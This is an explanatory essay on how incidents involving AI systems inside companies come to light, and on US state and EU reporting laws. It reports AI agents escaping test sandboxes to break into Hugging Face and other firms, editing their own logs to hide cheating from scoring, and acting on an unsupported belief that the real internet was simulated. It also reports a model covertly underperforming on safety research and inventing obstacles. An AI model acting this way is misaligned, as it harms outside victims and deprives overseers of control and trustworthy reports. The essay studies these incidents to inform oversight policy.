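In early 2023 a hacker got into the messaging system that OpenAI's staff used and took details of the company's technology from their discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told the staff and the board that April, but not the public or the FBI. *The New York Times* revealed the intrusion on 4 July 2024. According to the newspaper, the executives had reasoned that the hacker took nothing about customers or partners and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

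Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI later dismissed, had sent the board a memo arguing that the company did too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI said that his concerns had not led to his dismissal, and that it had dealt with the intrusion and told the board before he joined. The company strengthened its oversight of security in June 2024, for example by adding Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, to its board, but this was before the article appeared.

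In the second case, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India in 2022. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint safety board to approve such uses of OpenAI's most advanced models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* in June 2024 that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it confirmed that a small test had included results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had reviewed it only afterwards. Nobody has shown that the test harmed anyone, but the reversal is important because outsiders could not have checked the denial without Kokotajlo's account.

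The third case concerns what a company knew about a user. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that month that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over messages about violence. Some employees had wanted to alert the Canadian police, but the company decided that the messages did not show a credible and imminent plan. It contacted the police after the shooting.

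Canadian ministers then summoned the company's representatives. OpenAI told them that it had widened its criteria for alerting the police and would have reported the account under the new ones. It had already known about the messages for eight months, so the deaths and the public reaction to them prompted the change. The decision not to report the account is easier to criticise in hindsight. Most people who write violent messages never attack anyone, and reporting them all would expose many harmless users to the police.

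### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company did not know who was responsible and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

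On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model used only for research had been taking a test of hacking ability with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Running as agents, which carry out tasks on their own with software tools, they had got out of their isolated test environment and onto the internet.

OpenAI had missed several warnings. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives these dates:

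- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have.
- **27 June:** A security alert led staff to a hacking test whose agents were misusing an internal service. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
- **5 July:** After the service failed, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and later rebuilt it.
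- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.
- **8 July:** Agents found another way onto the internet.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** A new alert about OpenAI's own systems led to an investigation.
- **20 July:** Staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had left behind, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in.

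The takeover of the internal service was a near-miss for the outside world. The internal fix on 5 July closed the routes that staff knew about but left the agents just as likely to look for others, and the next one led to Hugging Face within days. OpenAI shared the technical part of the lesson by reporting the weakness to the service's developer on 6 July.

Knowledge was scattered within OpenAI, as it had been at Boeing. The leaders who handled the July failure did not know how significant the agents' messages to each other were, although other employees had seen such messages in May and June. The EPA's rule treats a company as having information once any employee able to understand the danger has learned it, so by that standard OpenAI arguably had the information by late June. The evidence suggests that OpenAI failed to understand the information rather than chose to hide it, but that evidence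 comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI would probably have found the breach even if Hugging Face had said nothing, because the alert on 19 July came from activity inside OpenAI and the login details would have pointed to the victim. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have told the public without Hugging Face's announcement. As it was, Hugging Face had already announced the attack and gone to the police, so OpenAI could hardly admit its role to Hugging Face and keep it from everyone else.

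In the first response from lawmakers, two members of the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and named the breach as an example of the danger, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The bill was only a proposal, and the changes that took effect were OpenAI's own. The company withdrew the test, shut down the research model and those derived from it, restricted internet access from its test systems and increased its monitoring of agents.

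### What came out after OpenAI's admission

OpenAI's first account was incomplete, and outsiders pressed for more. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding details, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions the day before. On 28 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had also used exposed login details to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts in other tests. On 5 August its staff told a security conference that agents had been exchanging messages without permission.

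The full reports came on 26 August. OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page one. The journalist Emily Forlini noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI still had not released the instructions it gave the agents.

Later reports changed OpenAI's July account in two ways. OpenAI had written that its security team discovered the unusual activity internally, which was true of the alert on 19 July but left out the earlier ones. It had also written that the models were looking for the test's solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring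 worked, so that they could disguise their cheating. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's August summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), still listed looking up solutions online as a primary driver, though it also described the agents' concern with scoring.

The outside investigation was limited. The three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, took no payment and read more than a thousand transcripts. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Their remit did not cover the earlier incidents during training or how OpenAI had investigated and responded. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they wrote that, except where noted, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions.

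This means nobody independent has examined the missed warnings of May, June and early July. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and says it is still reviewing its procedures. Its account is more believable because it includes dates that embarrass the company. But the published reports don't fully explain why staff let the test continue on 27 June, which is the most important question for other companies.

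### Anthropic's search of its logs

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) gives OpenAI's disclosure as the reason. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had identified three incidents in which Claude had broken into the real systems of outside organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July, and encouraged other companies to carry out similar reviews.

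In each test, Anthropic had told Claude to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the security company that ran the test environment. In one case, Claude attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. In another, it published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

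Anthropic attributed its search to another company's disclosure, which is direct evidence of a kind that the earlier cases mostly lack. The search took about a day, so Anthropic could have found the April incident months earlier if it had looked. It later explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring had largely missed tests, especially those that outside partners ran. It had reviewed most test transcripts only by sampling them after the fact.

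In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found that its first search had also left out a set of tests with internet access. These tests contained the fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. Anthropic (2026) reported on 9 September that this search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

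Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning how well a model's behavior matches its developers' intentions. It based this on Claude's written reasoning, which repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. In September it concluded that this reasoning was biased and that the models had behaved recklessly. When researchers reran the worst case with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model mostly kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

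The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims in July, and blamed its wish to publish quickly. Disclosure within six days let other companies check their systems, but its explanation was too favourable to the model. Publishing early and correcting the explanation in public six weeks later was probably better than waiting to publish, as long as readers of the first version also see the second. METR has since agreed to investigate the four incidents, with wider access than it had at OpenAI.

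### Meta and Google

Meta's case became public on 5 August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that a configuration error gave the model internet access. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the technology publication The Information broke the story, that Irregular had run the test and that Meta promised "a full retrospective" once it had the facts. The radio journalist Huo Jingnan called Meta's statement "very brief and vague" in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (2026). Meta did not name the company its model had entered.

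Two days later, US Senator Blunt Rochester responded with a letter about Meta's incident, arguing that the country could not wait for a more serious one before setting federal testing standards and disclosure obligations (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026).

Google took longer to disclose its incidents. Its Gemini model broke into three companies in May, also during a test by Irregular. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google learned of this at the end of July and decided it did not need to tell the public. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported them. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, observed that until then Google had been one of the only AI companies that had not disclosed a security lapse.

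The headline of TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) says Google kept the matter quiet "for months". By its own account, Google had known for about seven weeks and had not noticed during the rest of the time since May.

Anthropic's search probably led indirectly to Google's discovery. Anthropic told Irregular about its incidents on 27 July, Irregular began its own investigation, and Google learned of the Gemini incidents within days. A contractor that finds a fault in one client's tests has reason to check its other clients' tests. Meta may have learned of its case in the same way, although the published accounts do not describe how it found out.

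If so, the disclosures had much the same effect as the Japanese regulator's 2006 order to power companies, except that nobody ordered these searches. Comparing Anthropic and Google also suggests that finding an incident and publishing it are separate steps. The two companies had similar incidents in the same contractor's tests and learned of them within about a week of each other, but only Anthropic published before a newspaper did. The law may have allowed either choice.

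The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, detected an incident itself rather than learning of it from someone else's disclosure. It had deliberately given the models internet access, and on 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how they stopped the tests within an hour and found that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by an Anthropic model and two by an OpenAI model. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project, which a human volunteer rejected. The institute published its findings on 4 August and is now checking its past tests for incidents it may have missed.

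### Incidents with no outside victim

Internal deployment can go wrong without affecting anyone outside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes failures that the company's standard tests had missed. They appeared when a small number of employees used a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, designed new tests and monitoring based on the failures, and then restored limited access. It published the account without being forced to by a journalist or victim.

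Such incidents can also leak if enough employees notice. Bonifield (2026) reported for The Verge that an AI agent at Meta had given an engineer's colleague bad technical advice. As a result, employees could see company and user data without permission for almost two hours. The Information reported the incident first, and Meta said nobody had mishandled user data.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published on 4 November 2026, reports a problem much harder for an outsider to discover. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when they asked it to help with safety research. OpenAI then tested it on matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research into making models more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety tasks and about 16% in the others, and did not disclose that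 it had done worse work. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

Only OpenAI was in a position to reveal this, for several reasons. The poor work harmed nobody outside who might complain. Any single failure also looked ordinary, because the model failed to complete 84% of the items even when it was doing its better work. A standard calculation shows how many attempts it takes to see the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 16% and 10% at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs this many independent items in each group:

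*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.16 × 0.84 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.16 − 0.10)² ≈ 490

An employee who saw a few disappointing results could not have told whether the model was underperforming or the tasks were hard. Outsiders can use the released model and could try to repeat the comparison now that OpenAI has described it. But they would have had little reason to suspect the problem before, and they lack the saved versions of the model that showed the gap growing during training. OpenAI's own monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

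The underperformance was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, so it mainly objected that the model had not been open about underperforming. The report is good evidence that companies sometimes publish embarrassing findings without outside pressure, but it cannot show how often they choose not to.

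### How many incidents remain unknown

Nobody can estimate the number of undisclosed incidents from this record, because of the same selection effect that distorts fraud statistics. A company that has announced nothing may have had no incidents, may not have searched for them, or may have found some and kept quiet. Google was in the last position from the end of July until 18 September, and outsiders could not distinguish it from a company with nothing to report.

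Victims do not reliably notice break-ins either. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but the first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed theirs. Nearly all the recorded break-ins happened during hacking tests, in which companies tell models to attack something and so have a clear reason to check what they attacked. Models doing ordinary work inside a company may get less scrutiny. The newsletter thezvi, commenting on OpenAI's July post, pointed out that most known escapes from test environments came to light because the models reported their finished work to their users. Escapes made for reasons other than finishing a task might never be discovered.

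Searches of old logs depend on accurate logs and on the software that reads them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had altered parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts examined. The changes were small, and the agents' written reasoning showed that they were meant to fool the automatic scoring, not human investigators. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the company's most serious incident because the monitor accepted the model's written claim that its surroundings were simulated. An investigator of the Hugging Face breach warned on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the breach "might be the last" major warning of its kind.

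## What the cases imply for reporting incidents inside AI companies

Most of the AI break-ins that became public in 2026 had a victim outside the company. When a model misbehaves during internal use, there may be no outside victim, and outsiders may not know the model exists. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any public release. Anthropic, for example, used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Outsiders can learn of an incident in that period only if it is exposed in one of the usual ways or the law requires a report.

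### Which exposure routes would still work

| Route | What it exposed | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | The Hugging Face breach | Someone outside is harmed and notices |
| Physical traces | The cause of the 737 MAX crashes | Evidence that the organisation cannot keep to itself |
| Outside scientists | The source of the Sverdlovsk anthrax | Access to victims, samples or data |
| Records requests | The Texas A&M infections and the Goldsboro memo | A public body that holds documents |
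| Courts | DuPont's PFOA data and Meta's Project Mercury | Someone with grounds to sue |
| Staff | Facebook's research on teenagers | An insider who understands the problem and will talk |

Victims can expose an incident only if the model reaches them and they notice. Some of the organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered had not noticed. When GPT-6 Astra did poor work on safety research, the only victim was OpenAI, so there was no outside victim to expose it.

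An AI incident usually leaves evidence more detailed than the wreckage of a plane crash. Logs can record each step a model took, along with its written reasoning, which is how Anthropic could find a January break-in seven months later. Companies can also rerun an incident under changed conditions, as Anthropic did with its worst case, while nobody can rerun a plane crash. But government investigators can reach a crash site, whereas outsiders see a company's logs only if the company lets them.

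That limits outside scientists too. They can test a released model and might reproduce a problem the company has kept quiet about. To test a model the company never releases, they need an invitation, and the company can set the terms. The remit of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach did not cover OpenAI's missed warnings.

Rivals are better placed to expose incidents in AI than they were in most of the earlier cases, because AI companies build similar models and hire the same contractors to test them. OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search its logs, and Anthropic's findings probably led to Google's. But the public won't learn of a fault this way if every company that finds it stays silent.

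Public records requests would hardly work for incidents at AI companies. Texas A&M had to release its documents because it is a public university, but AI companies are private. Requests to regulators would also fail because the three American states with reporting laws for advanced AI all exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California's legislature justified its exemption by arguing that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

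Courts can force a company to hand over logs and emails, but only after someone sues. Another company might sue if an AI model had entered its systems. If an incident has no victim, nobody has an obvious reason to sue, except perhaps an employee who claims that the company punished them for speaking up.

That leaves staff to expose incidents. OpenAI's executives told all their employees about the 2023 intrusion into the company's messaging system, and the story took about 15 months to reach a newspaper. If every insider is equally likely to leak, a tenth as many people would keep a secret ten times as long, or more than 12 years. Small teams can therefore keep secrets for a long time even in a company whose staff often leak. AI researchers often move between companies and journalists follow the industry closely, which makes leaks more likely. But trade secrecy discourages them, because an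 employee who shows a reporter internal documents may be breaking a contract.

When an internal incident has no victim, the public depends mainly on the company and a few of its employees to learn about it. This is the strongest argument for a legal duty to report.

### What American states require

The current reporting duties are in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315. All three apply to "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Because the threshold measures computation rather than ability, it excludes dangerous models trained with less computation.

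The laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same four ways:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

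"Catastrophic risk" is narrowly defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

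| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for a report | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after having facts to reasonably believe that one occurred |
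| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| First annual summary for lawmakers | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

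In all three states, a company must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) gives the date of New York's amendments, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the date of Illinois's signing.

A report needs little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description. The penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the penalty for a first violation is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. But most of the concealment in the earlier cases was silence rather than lying.

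Illinois adds a yearly independent audit, which will check whether a company has followed its published safety framework. The auditors must see unredacted versions of what the company has published. This should make it harder to neglect incidents altogether, but the audit does not directly cover the separate duty to report them.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act obliges the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Developers can meet this duty by following a voluntary code of practice. Its terms are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which sets different deadlines for a first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

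- Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights.
- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

The company then sends an update at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports are much more detailed than the American ones and must include an analysis of the root cause. The code defines near-misses but requires data on them only as part of a report on an actual serious incident.

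The code's five-day category covers cyberattacks without mentioning injury, so it comes closer to covering the Hugging Face breach than any state law does. It is unclear whether the breach counted, because the Act defines a serious incident by outcomes such as death, disrupted infrastructure or serious harm to property, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, and none of these clearly happened at Hugging Face. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The breach took place three weeks before enforcement could begin.

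### What protects employees who speak up

California and Illinois protect "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not stop them from reporting, or punish them for reporting, a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable superior. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send the person who raised a concern a monthly update and tell directors about the reports every quarter.

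An engineer who only uses a model at work and sees it do something alarming may not be a covered employee. Older whistleblower laws fill part of this gap. Illinois amended its general whistleblower law so that any employee can report a violation of the new AI law in good faith. But an incident that companies do not have to report is not a violation, so an employee who isn't covered gets less protection for reporting it.

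New York's amended act has no section on whistleblowers. The European code mentions non-retaliation only as one example of a healthy risk culture. The experts who led its drafting asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated channel for disclosures about AI.

None of the American provisions described here protects an employee who goes to a newspaper, as Frances Haugen did, although an EU law on whistleblowers allows public disclosure in some circumstances. A whistleblower who stays within the American provisions can alert the authorities, but the public may never hear what was reported.

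### Why the Hugging Face breach may not have been reportable

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded that the state laws arguably did not cover the breach. Only California's law was in force that July, but the other state laws use identical definitions.

Three of the four categories drop out at once because they require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth has three parts, and an incident must satisfy all of them:

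1. **Deception of the developer.** The agents got round OpenAI's restrictions, but Arnold and Llerena thought they might simply have used every available means to solve the task. Nobody outside OpenAI then knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did.
2. **No test designed to provoke it.** The agents were taking a hacking test, but the test was not meant to make them attack a real company. This part is arguably met.
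3. **A materially greater catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest to satisfy. The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so it was a long way from 50 casualties or $1 billion.

The investigation published in August strengthens the case on the first part, because the agents were trying to hide their cheating from the automatic scoring. Whether a scoring program counts as the developer's "monitoring" is a legal question, but this was deception in the ordinary sense. On the third part, hundreds of agents had jointly carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control. Those are two of the three kinds of conduct in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. By then a regulator could reasonably have argued that the breach qualified, though a company's lawyers could still have disputed it.

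Other incidents fit the categories less well. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless, which is not one of the categories. Agents at OpenAI took over an internal service in early July, but nobody was hurt, so whether the incident fits depends on the same disputed third part. GPT-6 Astra covertly did poor work, which looks like deception, but it would be hard to show that this materially raised the risk of mass casualties.

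Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a company to report an incident only if it involved deception or a greater risk, when the authorities need the report to find out whether it did. California's deadline makes this worse, because the 15 days start when the company discovers a critical safety incident, and a company that is still unsure can argue that it has not discovered one. In New York and Illinois, the deadline starts when the company has a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, which leaves less room for delay.

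### Wider reporting before anyone is hurt

Arnold and Llerena want companies to report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. This would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Deception or loss of control would still be enough to require a report, but companies would also have to report incidents that involved neither. They argue that a category this wide is reasonable because the reports are short, and that lawmakers can keep the narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures. Under this proposal, OpenAI would very probably have had to report the July takeover inside the company, which was a near-miss.

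Canada's register of laboratory incidents is good evidence that compulsory reporting can work for events that hurt nobody, since nearly all the exposed people in it had no known or suspected infection. But a legal duty to report does not guarantee reporting by itself, as Texas A&M had such a duty and still hid a confirmed infection. The university's eventual penalty was $1 million, which is also the most an AI company would pay for a first violation.

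Boeing told only one of two FAA offices about the change to MCAS, which shows that it also matters who receives a report. Arnold and Llerena fear a similar problem in AI because a report may sit in a state agency with little authority or expertise. They want agencies to share reports with the federal government, and they criticise state limits on sharing companies' assessments of internal use. They also want agencies to have the power to investigate and write detailed rules.

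The three state laws also don't let the agency that receives an incident report order the company to stop using a model. By contrast, the CDC suspended Texas A&M's research within three months of the Brucella infection coming to light, and Japan's regulator shut the Shika reactor on the day the company confessed. The European Commission can demand information, obtain access to a model or have it recalled.

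### Voluntary sharing for near-misses

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) proposes compulsory formal reports to the authorities only for clearly defined incidents, with voluntary channels for near-misses and other early signs of trouble. The Forum argues that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to penalties, and that a flood of minor reports would hide the serious ones.

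Aviation supports much of this, because pilots send NASA many reports that the FAA does not use to discipline them. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA reporting programmes for different groups, including air traffic controllers, flight attendants, technicians and the agency's own employees. They also cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in which no single group saw everything. Controllers supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added detail to another 7%.

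But the forum's scheme differs from aviation's in who can report a hazard and who learns of it, the differences that matter most for concealment. A pilot can report to NASA without asking the airline, and NASA publishes the hazard for everyone. Under the forum's agreement of March 2025, companies decide what to share, and so far they have shared it only with other members. The agreement covers information about weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate them, and dangerous capabilities. The forum reports that sharing has led to concrete improvements in safety and security but does not describe them.

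The agreement was 16 months old when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had seen the first warnings in late May, and Google's model had entered three companies that month. Yet Anthropic said it searched its own logs because of OpenAI's public announcement. Members may have exchanged unpublished warnings. On the available evidence, though, the warning that led Anthropic to check came from the public announcement and not from the private channel meant to carry such warnings.

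The forum's worry about overloading the authorities is fair, even though it represents the companies that would have to report and wrote its proposal in May 2026, before these incidents became public. If companies had to report every odd result among hundreds of millions of transcripts, nobody could read all the reports. Requiring reports only when a model got past a control meant to contain it would remove most of them and still cover the takeover in July.

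### Regular reports on internal use

Maheshwari and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, propose that whenever companies deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, they write a risk report arguing why the deployment is safe. The same format would satisfy California, New York and the European code, and companies would give regulators details about threats from insiders in confidence. The two state laws already require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

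The main advantage of a regular report is that it does not depend on anyone deciding that an event was an "incident". It could also help when knowledge is scattered, as it was at Boeing and OpenAI. A form asking for every known case of a model getting past its controls would at least have made someone at OpenAI collect the answers.

The words "any assessment" weaken the rule, because a company that carries out fewer or weaker assessments has less to send. Arnold and Llerena point out that such a rule rewards companies for skipping assessments unless the law also sets minimum requirements for them. The state laws partly guard against this by requiring a company to publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses the risks of internal use, but the company writes that framework itself.

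Quarterly reports are also too slow for an emergency. The attack on Hugging Face began six days after OpenAI's internal fix on 5 July.

### Do companies already disclose enough?

Opponents of stricter reporting duties can argue that AI companies already publish embarrassing findings voluntarily, as OpenAI did in its report on GPT-6 Astra. They can also argue that companies find incidents by testing, so a law that makes trouble for a company whenever it finds one will lead to fewer tests.

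The record only partly supports the first claim. Of the ten AI cases compared earlier, the press revealed five, a victim one and companies four. Three of those four disclosures came after the Hugging Face breach had become public, so only the report on Astra was clearly unprompted. Google confirmed its incidents only after a newspaper had reported them. Arnold and Llerena also note that voluntary disclosure draws scrutiny to the wrong companies, because those that offer information attract more of it than those that offer none.

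The best evidence for the second claim comes from Meta, where researchers described tighter control of their work after Haugen's leak. But Meta feared bad publicity and lawsuits, and a confidential report to a regulator carries less risk of both, although a court might later order a company to produce its copy. Meta also continued to do research.

A duty to report can be designed to avoid most of this harm. Arnold and Llerena suggest minimum testing requirements, so that a company gains nothing by not looking for problems, and reports that companies can combine and make anonymous. They would also accept a simple notice while a company is still containing an incident, with the details to follow. The forum warns that short deadlines produce unreliable analysis. For example, Anthropic published an account of its own incidents in July and corrected it in September.

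### How far the comparison with other industries holds

A pilot's report of a confusing approach chart is useful to every crew that flies that approach. The lesson from an AI incident may be harder to share, because it may depend on one company's unreleased model, and a full explanation could reveal trade secrets or show attackers an unrepaired weakness. Confidential reporting is therefore easier to justify in AI than it was for Boeing's sensor warning, where the only secret was that the warning did not work.

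AI models also change much faster than aircraft. The FAA could ground a fleet whose design had barely changed in two years, but an AI company may have replaced a model before a regulator has read the report about it. A report remains useful if the cause outlasts the model, such as a badly isolated test environment or monitoring that misses what contractors do. Those problems caused most of the 2026 break-ins, and other companies could check for them within days.

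### Waiting for a visible accident

Some people who want stricter rules for AI hope that a frightening but limited accident will persuade governments to act. The earlier cases give some support to that hope. The United States ended its airborne alert flights after the Thule crash, the Soviet Union changed its reactors after Chernobyl, and Congress rewrote the rules for certifying aircraft after the 737 MAX crashes.

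This hope is much weaker if the most capable models are inside companies. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between internal and public models to grow, and companies may run internal models with fewer safeguards. The most informative near-misses would then happen where nobody outside can see them. A company could quietly fix each one and take its success as evidence that its safeguards work, as people did in the near-miss experiments. The first accident the public saw might be a large one, and lawmakers would have to respond without knowing about the smaller ones. The Frontier Model Forum, which opposes wide mandates, also warns against settling the rules under the pressure of a major incident.

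California, New York and the EU adopted their reporting rules before any AI model had caused a catastrophe, and Illinois's governor signed its law ten days before Hugging Face announced the breach. These laws are evidence that reform does not require visible harm. They also suggest that reform without a disaster tends to be modest, since three of the four categories of incident in the state laws apply only after harm has occurred.

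### The sceptics' reply

A sceptic could argue that it hardly matters whether internal incidents come out, because disclosure often changes little. No reform can be traced to the exposure of the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI or of Microsoft's test in India. The Goldsboro memo became public after the weapons had changed. Facebook's leak led to hearings but no comparable federal law, and the large settlement came nearly five years later, under threat of damages.

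This is a good argument against expecting new laws from each revelation. It is a weaker argument against disclosing incidents to warn other companies, because OpenAI's admission prompted searches elsewhere. The sceptic is right that those searches were voluntary and a lesser achievement than regulation.

California's first annual summary of critical safety incidents, due from January 2027, will be a small test of the current laws. It will give only anonymous, combined information about the incidents the state has reviewed. In 2026, models from four companies entered other organisations' systems without permission. If the summary counts none of these, the most likely explanation is that the definition of a critical safety incident is too narrow, and lawmakers will have a concrete reason to change it.
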